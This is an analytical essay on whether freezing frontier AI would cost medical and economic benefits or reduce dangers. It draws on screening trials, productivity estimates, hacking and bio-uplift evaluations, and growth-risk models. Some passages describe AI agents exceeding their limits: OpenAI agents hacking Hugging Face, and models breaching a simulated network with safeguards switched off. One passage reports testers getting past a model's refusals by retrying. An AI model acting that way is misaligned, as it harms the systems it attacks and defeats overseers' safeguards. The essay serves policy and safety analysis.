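Emma Pierson, an AI professor whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Surgeons removed her ovaries a few weeks before she wrote *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026). Despite her personal stake in a cure, she hopes for delays in AI, partly because she thinks its effects reach far beyond medicine and society is unprepared for them.

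Pierson also doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. She argues that AI has advanced fastest in fields such as chess, mathematics and coding, where it can practise endlessly and get immediate feedback. Cancer researchers have limited data, can't experiment freely on patients and must wait for the results of trials. Pierson is certain that AI will contribute to a cure, but she points out that scientists have yet to take full advantage of existing systems.

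Her essay describes a more capable model that was less useful for medicine. Anthropic feared that someone might use Fable 5 to develop a biological weapon, so it released the model with a temporary block on answers to most basic biology questions. Researchers could therefore do less cancer research with it than with weaker models. A few days later, the American government barred foreigners from using Fable 5, and Anthropic shut it down altogether. Stronger models will do little for medicine if companies can't give biologists access without also helping attackers.

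The journalist Kelsey Piper, who expects AI to transform much else, shares some of Pierson's doubts. In a debate with Demsas, she argued that language models do best at tasks where someone can check the answer, and that curing cancer involves many tasks where nobody can. Demsas is more hopeful, partly because AI is good at finding patterns and could help doctors catch cancers early. Nearly all patients with localised breast cancer survive at least five years, compared with about a third of those whose cancer has spread. But early detection, like the tumour-spotting on R Street's list, may not need stronger models.

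Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, goes further and calls a cure for cancer a false promise that AI companies use to justify a dangerous race (Center for Humane Technology's *Why superintelligence won't cure cancer*). Marcus, in *F Cancer*, agrees with much but not all of her essay on the subject, especially its objection to "technosolutionism", the faith that technology will solve such problems.

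Proponents accept that many of these bottlenecks are real, and Amodei listed most of them in 2024. He argues that a virtual biologist would work on them too, for example by inventing better measurements or growing cells that predict more accurately how a drug will affect people. A single experiment might still take months, but AI could run thousands of projects at once. Barnett's general workers could also help build the laboratories and factories these projects would need.

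This is a good answer to the complaint that AI can only analyse existing data. It is a weaker answer to the delays of human trials, because thousands of new drugs would need thousands of trials, and enough patients and doctors for all of them. Amodei warns that AI will overload the current regulatory system unless regulators reform it. He wants them to set standards now for accepting computer predictions in place of some animal tests and for using simulated comparison groups in trials. But those reforms would also speed up drugs that scientists design with today's AI, so some of the time he hopes to save doesn't depend on more capable models.

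Amodei is also optimistic that new medicines will be used after approval, because doctors and patients generally adopt them. Hepatitis C is a counterexample. Existing drugs cure about 95% of patients who take them, yet two-thirds of people with the disease do not get proper treatment, according to reporting that Demsas cites.

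## How much today's AI could still deliver

Many of AI's benefits may be going unused, much like the drugs for hepatitis C. If so, premise 1 is weaker than it looks, because the benefits would keep growing after capability was frozen. Hospitals could go on installing existing systems, and companies could go on learning which tasks to give them.

Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, accepts that stopping may cause some short-term economic pain and wants the industry to work on spreading the technology it has. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, goes further in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, arguing that if the world prevents a runaway advance to superintelligence, "we may lose surprisingly little". A still bolder claim is that a carefully aimed halt could speed up medical research. Ralston's point is mainly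 about how people use today's models, while the bolder claims also depend on building new specialised AI.

### Why use lags behind invention

Diffusion, the spread of an existing technology through firms, hospitals and households, usually takes much longer than invention. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI produces benefits when people deploy it, not when a company develops it. They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan uses software as an example. The method is the language model and the product is an AI code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps, and much later everyone might have software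 made just for them.

The last stage can take decades. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can see the problems this causes. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation or another outside constraint still holds up the rest. They add that in law, competition can cancel out the gains, because each side's faster work makes more work for the other.

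AI tools can be available long before many people use them. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Most American doctors said in a survey that they used AI, but this included using it to transcribe dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

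OpenAI calls unused potential the "capability overhang". Its *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) compared subscribers on the same monthly plan by how much reasoning OpenAI's models did for them. Users at the 95th percentile used seven times as much as the typical user. Among active users of the business version, 19% had never tried data analysis. But OpenAI profits when people use AI more, and more reasoning does not necessarily mean more benefit. Anthropic (2026) offers somewhat better evidence that experienced users attempt more valuable tasks and are more likely to succeed at them. Some of that difference may arise because people who do badly with AI stop using it. But if much of it comes from learning, people would keep getting more out of the same models for years after a freeze.

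The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects superintelligence within about a decade, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption. Hospitals still have no good AI for predicting sepsis, but one study found that 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. That is far above the 12% found in another survey, probably in part because the two surveys asked different questions. Neither survey shows how much patients gained.

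Fast diffusion would both help and hurt the case for a freeze, because people would get the benefits of today's models soon, but new gains from those models would also run out sooner. If diffusion is slow, today's models would keep bringing improvements for decades under a freeze, and better models would have taken a long time to help anyway.

A freeze might even speed up adoption. While models improve every few months, a robot maker has good reason to wait for the next model before settling on a design, and a firm may put off reorganising its work. If they knew the best model would stay the same for ten years, they would have less reason to wait.

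Narayanan and Kapoor don't themselves call for a freeze. They think the speed of capability gains matters little for benefits or risks, and they want policymakers to concentrate on deployment. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In September 2025 they thought this was nowhere near. Progress in automating AI research since then makes that judgement doubtful, although it doesn't help hospitals change faster.

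### Breast scans, software and proofs

Breast screening provides some of the best evidence that existing AI can improve medicine. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each scan. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this method or AI-supported reading. Transpara, a specialised network for reading breast scans, sent low- and intermediate-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and it helped the radiologists interpret the images (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

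Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists with AI support caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for those without it, and did not raise more false alarms. In earlier results from the trial, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance, and the trial has not yet shown fewer deaths.

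A freeze on frontier models would not take any of this away, and other countries could still adopt it, but with or without a freeze, their hospitals would need to test and adjust it first. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past scans from five British screening services. Counting cancers that appeared during 39 months of follow-up, the AI caught 54% and the first human reader caught 44%. The researchers then ran the system at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and had to reset the threshold for flagging a possible cancer because the new scans differed from the old ones.

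In software, AI has raised output much more at the start of the process than at the end. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied programmers' output after they began using AI tools. According to a summary MIT Sloan published in September, coding activity rose by up to 180%, but releases of finished software rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) adds that the study found more new applications across software marketplaces without a corresponding rise in total use.

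Checking the extra code that AI coding assistants produce takes up some of the time they save. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) tracked open-source projects before and after they gained access to GitHub Copilot, one such assistant, and compared them with projects that did not have it. The projects with Copilot produced more code, much of it from less active contributors, but each proposed change needed more review and correction. Companies might get more from today's coding models by improving how they test and release software.

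The missing downloads are harder to interpret. They might mean that good new programs haven't reached their users yet, or that people already have most of the apps they want. In the second case, neither wider adoption nor a stronger coding model would add much. Download counts also exclude software that companies build only for themselves, so the study probably understates the benefits.

Mathematics has fewer of these obstacles. Mathematicians can use a proof as soon as they have checked it, and checking needs no patients or factories. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Buterin mentions shows that AI can already settle problems that people had failed to solve for more than a century. Under a freeze that allowed the use of existing models, mathematicians could keep giving them unsolved problems and might get many more results. Most people would notice little difference in their lives,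 though, because new mathematics often has no practical use for decades.

### Growth with capability held still

Anthropic estimated in 2025 that existing models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This is the closest thing to a forecast for a freeze, because it assumes that models don't improve. Anthropic had its model Claude review 100,000 of Claude's conversations and estimate how long a professional would need for each task with and without help. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without help, and Claude appeared to save 80% of that time. Anthropic then weighted the savings by how much employers spend on each kind of work.

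Anthropic's estimate leaves out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. Randomised trials, many of them with older models, have typically found smaller time savings, ranging from 14% to 56%, and one found that AI slowed people down. In January 2026 Anthropic cut its estimate of the boost to annual labour productivity growth to between 1.0 and 1.2 percentage points, because Claude fails at some tasks. The Decoder reported that the estimate fell again, to between 0.6 and 0.8 points, after allowing for essential parts of jobs that AI can't speed up. After ten years, labour productivity would be almost 20% higher than otherwise under the original estimate, and about 6% higher under the lowest.

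Other estimates are lower still. According to Conversable Economist (2026), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects 0.2 to 0.4 points a year if adoption is slow, and up to 1.3 if adoption is fast and AI also becomes more capable. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), the RAND comparison of Tool World and Agent World, estimates only 0.2 points from AI that never does more than assist people.

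All these figures probably understate what AI could still deliver after a freeze in December 2026. Anthropic measured the models of 2025. Today's models are much stronger and can do long tasks without supervision.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* separates what AI can do from how much people use it, which allows a rough calculation with more recent numbers. In its model, the gain to the economy depends on the product of three numbers: the share of tasks AI affects, the fraction of the time people use it for those tasks, and the gain each time they do. In mid-2026, AI affected about 14% of tasks, and people used it for those tasks about 10% of the time. For the third number, a gain of 0.35 means roughly 40% more output from the same work.

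| Case | Share of tasks affected | How often people use AI for them | Gain each time | Product | Increase in GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.005 | Under 1% |
| Capability frozen, AI used every time | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.049 | About 7% |
| Modest scenario, 2030 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.012 | 1.6% |
| Middle scenario, 2030 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.054 | 8.3% |
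| Extreme scenario, 2030 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.240 | 32% |

The GDP figures for the three scenarios come from the paper, and those in the top two rows are approximations scaled from them. By these approximations, wider use alone could raise AI's contribution about tenfold and bring almost as much as the middle scenario, though probably later than 2030. The extreme scenario would bring more than four times as much.

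The 14% figure is conservative because it reflects tasks for which people already used Claude in late 2025. It leaves out tasks that AI could do but few people had tried. If today's models could help with 30% of tasks, the frozen economy would gain about 15%. The economic model also leaves out physical work. Some optimists expect growth above 5% a year even if general AI stops improving in 2027, because engineers would continue adapting it to robots. That forecast is a guess, and training robots also takes a lot of computing power, so limits on chips would slow that work too.

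Whatever the exact figure, the gains from spreading today's AI are limited. Once people use it wherever it helps, the economy is permanently larger but gets no further growth from this source, whereas better models would keep increasing the possible gains. This limit matters more in a freeze lasting decades than in a pause of a few years. Even with rapid progress in AI, the economist Charles Jones expects only a modest effect on growth for a decade or two, according to Conversable Economist. If he is right, a short pause would reduce growth only slightly. Jones is also an author of Anthropic's scenarios, including the extreme one, but the paper does not say how likely any of them is.

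### Specialised AI as an alternative

Aguirre would let companies keep building new AI systems, but not ones that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once, because he thinks the worst danger comes from that combination. He calls systems that lack one of these traits Tool AI. A protein predictor, for example, is highly capable but narrow, and a system that only answers questions can know about many subjects without acting on its own. He argues that physics needs better tools for its physicists, not artificial replacements for them. He accepts that cures would take longer this way and calls the delay "a real cost".

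Aguirre's proposal is less strict than a freeze on all AI because it would let companies keep improving these tools. But it could be stricter on the leading models of 2026, which are already capable across many fields and work for long periods on their own. If those models cross his line, people would lose some benefits that a simple freeze would preserve, such as those of coding agents.

A narrower halt would stop only the work that leads towards recursive self-improvement, such as AI research done by AI and the design of better chips. The argument for it is that fields like biology and materials could then advance faster than they do today. Models are good at what their developers train them on, and AI companies now spend heavily on training them to write code and do AI research. If they couldn't, they might put the money, computing power and researchers into those other fields instead.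 Without a halt, companies racing to improve AI might also outbid scientists for computing power. Under the halt, research would eventually fall behind where self-improving AI could have taken it, but that might take years.

One guess is that devoting a frontier model's entire computing and data budget to biology would make it 10 to 100 times better at biology. No experiment supports that range, and it's unclear what "100 times better" would mean. It might mean more correct predictions, which would not necessarily lead to more medicines. More computing power also can't supply measurements that nobody has made, and Pierson's point that cancer researchers have limited data applies to specialised models too.

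The guess also depends on skills learned in one field helping little in others. If that is true, much of a general model's training does little for its biology skills, and a biology model is unlikely to become good at AI research. If skills carry over, specialising helps less, and the biology model may not be as safe as it looks. Developers could also argue that they need to train a model on AI research to make it better at biology, and regulators would find it hard to prove them wrong.

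People who favour the narrow halt admit that it would be harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Inspectors would have to know what data and exercises went into every large training run, not just how much computing power it used. But AI companies would have less reason to cheat, because they could stay in business by selling specialised products.

Specialised AI has often depended on advances in general AI. AlphaFold 2 uses a version of attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which researchers first developed to translate languages. A ban on research into general methods, like the one in the draft international agreement, might therefore slow specialised systems even while exempting them. General models can also write the code for specialised ones and help scientists interpret the results. A freeze would preserve that help at today's already high level, so specialised AI could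 keep improving for some time. Barnett objects that new treatments also need factories and hospitals, but this affects how quickly people would benefit, and human workers can build those too.

Someone could also use a strong biology model to design a dangerous virus. Defenders of the narrow halt accept this, but they regard it as an ordinary danger of technology, which existing laws and institutions can handle. They compare it to search engines, which also made dangerous knowledge easier to find. The comparison is weak, because a search engine finds what other people have written, while a biology model is meant to work out things nobody has written down. If specialisation did make a model 100 times better at biology, some of that improvement would help attackers too.

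Developers could let only vetted scientists use a model that can help design biological weapons, which would reduce the danger but also slow the model's spread. Laws against dangerous AI could prevent such a model from being built at all. The superintelligence bill that Sanders and Casar introduced bans any system with this ability, even one built to cure cancer.

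## Which dangers would remain after a freeze

Premise 2, that the dangers of today's AI would outlast a freeze, is true of some dangers but not others. Criminals who use AI to break into computer networks could go on doing so, but an accident with a system that nobody has built yet could not happen while the freeze held. A distinction from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) helps to sort these dangers. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, the longer people go without a defence against asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. A step risk comes from passing from one condition to another, and people run it only once. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) uses a clearer name for it, transition risk.

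State risks build up over time. If the yearly chance of a disaster is small and constant, waiting twice as long roughly doubles the total risk, which is a reason to hurry towards a safer condition, if one exists. Transition risks are a reason to prepare first, because the danger depends more on how well people have prepared than on how long the transition takes. Bostrom gives the example of a minefield, where running across twice as fast does not halve the danger.

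Misuse of today's models, for hacking or biological weapons, is a state risk. So is misbehaviour by those models, because each day of use is another chance for it. Creating AI far more capable than people is the clearest transition risk. The state risks make up D, the harm today's systems would do, and the transition accounts for much of N, the harm expected from new ones.

### Breaking into networks

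The best recent evidence on hacking comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Two OpenAI models attacked the hardest simulated company network AISI has built and broke into it in every run they completed, with no human help.

In April a model had become the first to complete an earlier AISI simulation, but that network was small and weakly defended. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing,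 and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, at a median cost of $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse to help with hacking. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The result therefore doesn't mean that a customer using the public version could break into a real company. All the runs had the same target, so they are better evidence of the models' reliability than of their ability to get into other kinds of network.

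The security company Irregular got more mixed results when it tested models on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, up from 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier, called Elite.

OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical", and AISI thinks its own results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model qualifies if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. Zero Energy is fairly direct evidence of the second ability. Irregular's results leave more doubt about the first, at least for GPT-6 Astra.

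The low cost matters as much as the success rate. At $168 a run, a criminal with $10,000 could pay for about 60 attempts and run them all at once. Defenders at real companies might notice most of these, but many small businesses, schools and clinics have nobody watching at night. This danger would remain after a freeze for as long as someone could use such a model without its safeguards.

### Helping someone make a biological weapon

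The evidence on biological weapons is less alarming, but the most realistic experiment is also more than a year old. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and the best AI models of mid-2025, with the models' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus, without being taught how to do them.

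Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). AI made no clear difference to any single task either, although people who had it did somewhat better on four of the five. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. During the trial, the people with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

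So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Its results are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The trial also found signs of a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the range of uncertainty includes no benefit.

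AI helped novices much more with work they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biological security, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

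One way to reconcile the two studies is that AI can supply information but not tacit knowledge, biologists' term for the know-how that people gain only by doing experiments. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans point out another problem with the laboratory trial. They and a colleague, working with RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so some of the novices who failed in 2025 might do better now, although others would have failed through clumsy work even with correct advice.

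Scientists at SecureBio also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. They base this judgement on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but the trial gives some reason to question it. Nearly half of the people who had only the internet failed to grow cells, a basic skill, in eight weeks. However, a determined attacker could take longer or find an accomplice who already had the skill.

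Anthropic has also seen worrying signs. In an October reply to a critic, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei mentioned "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which are experiments on how much AI helps people with biology. He added that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He was defending his company's safety record, but the strict filters he was explaining had also lost it business.

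These findings leave the size of the danger very uncertain. A freeze would preserve models that are more than a year newer than those in the laboratory trial and give better advice, so the trial probably understates how much help the newer models could give. Even a small increase in the number of capable attackers would matter, because one successful attack could kill a great many people.

### How danger can grow while capability stands still

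A freeze on the frontier would not stop weaker developers from reaching it. The most important of these are the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures the gap by finding which closed models the best open ones resemble. AISI used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and simulated networks, including the one that a model first completed in April, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

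| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap between releases | Cost of open and closed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 and $15.17 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 and $85 per run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 and $12.50 per task |
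| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None: worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | $1.19 and about $85 per run |

The last closed-model cost is for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because AISI gives no cost for Sonnet. AISI estimates from these results that the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. It is less confident in the network results because they come from fewer tests.

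OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If the lag stayed the same, an open-weight model equally good at hacking would appear between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough because AISI measured the lag before open-weight developers had tried to match the largest recent jumps in closed models, which may take them longer.

Once such a model appeared, the Zero Energy test would become much more relevant to ordinary companies. AISI had to switch off the safeguards to run the test, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove them. Some models have hardly any safeguards to begin with. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by trying again a few times. The danger could therefore increase sharply in the first year of a freeze, even if no developer surpassed the best model of December 2026.

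How far other developers could catch up would depend on the rules of the freeze. A freeze that only banned surpassing the frontier would let every developer reach it. The draft international agreement would stop most of them, because its limit on training applies to everyone and is well below what the best models need. Neither would affect weights that developers had already published. The company behind a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model, but it loses these options once the weights are public. AISI calls this a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

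While the lag lasts, companies with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards. If AI keeps improving, each new closed model gives defenders another head start, but the attacks that follow are also stronger. Under a freeze, defenders would get only one more head start, lasting a few months, but no later models would make attacks stronger still.

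People would also find new uses for the models they already had. In Zhang's study, AI working alone often did better than novices working with it, so the novices weren't getting all the help it could give. Today's models could keep bringing new benefits for years, partly because people would learn to use them better, but attackers would learn too. They might even learn faster than hospitals, since they don't need approval from a regulator or a committee.

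### How danger can fall

Defenders, however, would face attackers whose tools had stopped improving. A company could run the best available model on its own software, repair the flaws it found, and repeat. After enough rounds, an attacker with the same model would have trouble finding anything new without spending much more money or using it more skilfully. If models keep improving, software that is secure against this year's models may not be secure against next year's, so the company has to keep starting again.

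These repairs would reach some systems slowly. Hospitals and power stations keep old software out of the same habits that keep old technology in air traffic control, and replacing it can be expensive or dangerous. New programs would bring new flaws, and AI coding assistants have increased the amount of code that people need to check. The National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to act now, but many won't. A freeze would give them more time to act, but it wouldn't require them to.

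Safeguards on closed models would probably improve as well. Developers could spend years learning how people get round the restrictions on the same few models and closing those gaps. Tests would also stay useful for longer. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to take much longer for models to beat Zero Energy, but they did so the first time AISI tried them. After a freeze, testers could build a harder test and use it to check whether safeguards and defences were improving.

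Biological defences can't be updated overnight the way software can, so governments would have to rely on slower measures, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what they are making and who wants it. These measures work equally well whether someone gets advice from an AI or a textbook, so they don't depend on controlling AI. They take years to negotiate and put into practice, which is an argument for freezing AI in the meantime.

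A long freeze wouldn't necessarily be much more dangerous than a short one if defenders kept making progress. Suppose, using invented figures, that today's systems carried a constant 1% chance of catastrophe each year. The risk over a 50-year freeze would be about 40%. If the yearly chance started at 1% but fell by a tenth every year as defenses improved, the total would be under 10%, and extending the freeze would add almost nothing to it. If open-weight models doubled the starting chance to 2% and it fell at the same rate, the total would be about 18%.

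The risk over the first ten years changes less, from a little under 10% with a constant rate to about 6% with a falling one. Adaptation therefore weakens the argument against a freeze least in the early years, when open-weight models may still be catching up and most organisations haven't yet repaired their systems.

### Losing control of AI

In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Joe Benton, who had recently left Anthropic's safety team, called it one of several "increasingly concerning" incidents. He thinks Anthropic has avoided anything as severe partly through luck, and expects much worse if AI keeps advancing at this pace without more attention to safety (Benton 2026, *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*).

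Similar incidents could happen during a freeze, because the agents would still be in use. Companies could reduce this risk by isolating the agents better and watching them more closely, without having to redo the work for a stronger model every few months. But Benton most fears systems that don't exist yet. Benton expects that within a couple of years people may share the world with agents smarter than any human, and that humanity may not survive. A freeze that worked would keep those agents from being built.

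In October, the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of this danger in the models it had in July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was probably low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

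Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Anthropic's own reasoning also depends partly on what the models can't do. Its *Risk Report* (2026) begins its case by claiming that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. It lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

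If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, a freeze would keep those limits in place, while further progress would weaken them. Developers would then need safeguards or training methods that work on stronger models, and according to METR, they had not yet shown that they could provide them. This is the strongest evidence that a freeze would avoid a danger and not just postpone a benefit.

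But the October judgement covered Anthropic's models as of July, and a freeze in December would preserve stronger ones. OpenAI's progress between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly an evaluation can go out of date, at least for hacking. METR's conclusion may still hold for the newer models, but someone would need to check.

Existing models can help people build better ones, so a freeze that let laboratories keep using them for this might not hold. The transition could then happen anyway, possibly in secret and with less preparation. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more of Anthropic's private data, agreed that catastrophic risk from automated AI research had been low in July. But METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

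Even an effective freeze would prevent the transition to superintelligence only while the freeze lasted. If people later decided to build superintelligence, they would face the risk of that transition then. How much the delay had helped would depend on what they had learned in the meantime.

A freeze would therefore keep the dangers of hacking and biological weapons, although both could rise at first and later fall. It would also keep the danger of accidents with the agents already in use, but it would mostly avoid the danger of losing control of far stronger systems. Someone who worries mainly about criminals and terrorists has good reason to take premise 2 seriously, while someone who shares Benton's fear could accept the premise completely and still want a freeze.

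## Whether more capable AI would reduce the dangers

If hacking and biological weapons would stay dangerous during a freeze, the safest course might be to keep developing AI until it can protect people from both. This is premise 3. More generally, a society that has already invented something dangerous may be safer if it goes on to invent protections than if it stops. Economists have built a model that helps show when this is true.

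### The danger of standing still

The philosopher Will MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to stagnation. A video summary by A Happier World gives the example of a world that kept 1920s technology forever, which would have run out of fossil fuels and collapsed. Staying at today's level of technology isn't safe either, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics are possible, and the chance that one of them happens grows with time.

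The summary also suggests how a halt to AI might slow progress in other fields. By one estimate, each doubling of technology takes four times as much research effort as the one before. With a fixed number of researchers, a doubling that took 10 years would be followed by one that took 40 years and another that took 160. The number of human researchers can't grow forever, but AI could do more of the work. A freeze might therefore hold back research that makes people safer. But existing AI would still help with research, so the slowdown would be much milder than the stagnation MacAskill describes.

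In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner express the general idea mathematically. They study catastrophes that would kill everyone or do equally complete and permanent harm. Their simplest model assumes that technology keeps advancing along a fixed path. At each level of technology, A, there is some chance of catastrophe per year, called the hazard rate, δ(A). This rate is never zero, and it depends only on the level of technology, not on how quickly people reached it.

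The total risk, X, is the hazard rate at each level multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels:

X = ∫ δ(A) × (dt/dA) dA

Here dt/dA is the time society takes to advance by one unit of technology, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X). Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it can't increase X. If later technology becomes safe quickly enough to keep X finite, a burst of faster progress improves the chance of survival. Otherwise it makes no difference, because a catastrophe eventually happens anyway. Aschenbrenner writes in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that "it is stagnation that is risky". Permanent stagnation is the worst case because the hazard rate then stays above zero forever and the chance of survival falls to zero.

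A fuller version of the model gives a reason to expect later technology to be safer. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, so a sensible government gives up more consumption for safety. In this version, risk rises and then falls, as pollution often does when countries develop.

The gain from speed can be small, though. In one simulation, the yearly risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1% and humanity has about a 65% chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. If the jump itself had more than about a 1.1% chance of causing catastrophe, it would do more harm than good.

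### When faster progress adds risk

The result changes for transition risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner model by making the hazard rate depend on the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ (zeta). The table shows what happens if society makes the same advances twice as fast under the same safety policy.

| Source of danger | ζ | Total risk at double speed | Danger from this source during a complete halt |
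|---|---|---|---|
| Living with existing technology | 0 | Halves | Continues |
| Each new step, at any speed | 1 | Stays the same | None |
| Steps that are more dangerous when rushed | 2 | Doubles | None |

The Faster, Please! newsletter article *AI acceleration* applies the model to AI as if only the first row mattered. It argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of 20 means less time exposed to the risks. Moving faster reduces only the state risk, however. If each step had a 1% chance of ending in disaster, ten steps would carry a total risk of almost 10% at any speed. Charles Jones, one of the economists behind Anthropic's growth scenarios, has modelled AI risk in this second way.

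Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a newer version of their paper that the safest rate of technological growth is "typically positive" and may be high. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on that version, goes further, claiming that slower progress is safer only under "extremely narrow conditions". But it also quotes a passage explaining that faster growth increases transition risk if the danger rises faster than the pace of experiments. Nobody knows whether AI development meets that condition. Companies that race to release models may well test them less carefully, which would put AI in the third row.

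Faster progress can also be more dangerous if safety policy doesn't keep up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which policy improves on a fixed schedule, so that the hazard at time t is the level of technology divided by (1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as 1 + t to the power 1.5, the cumulative hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain.

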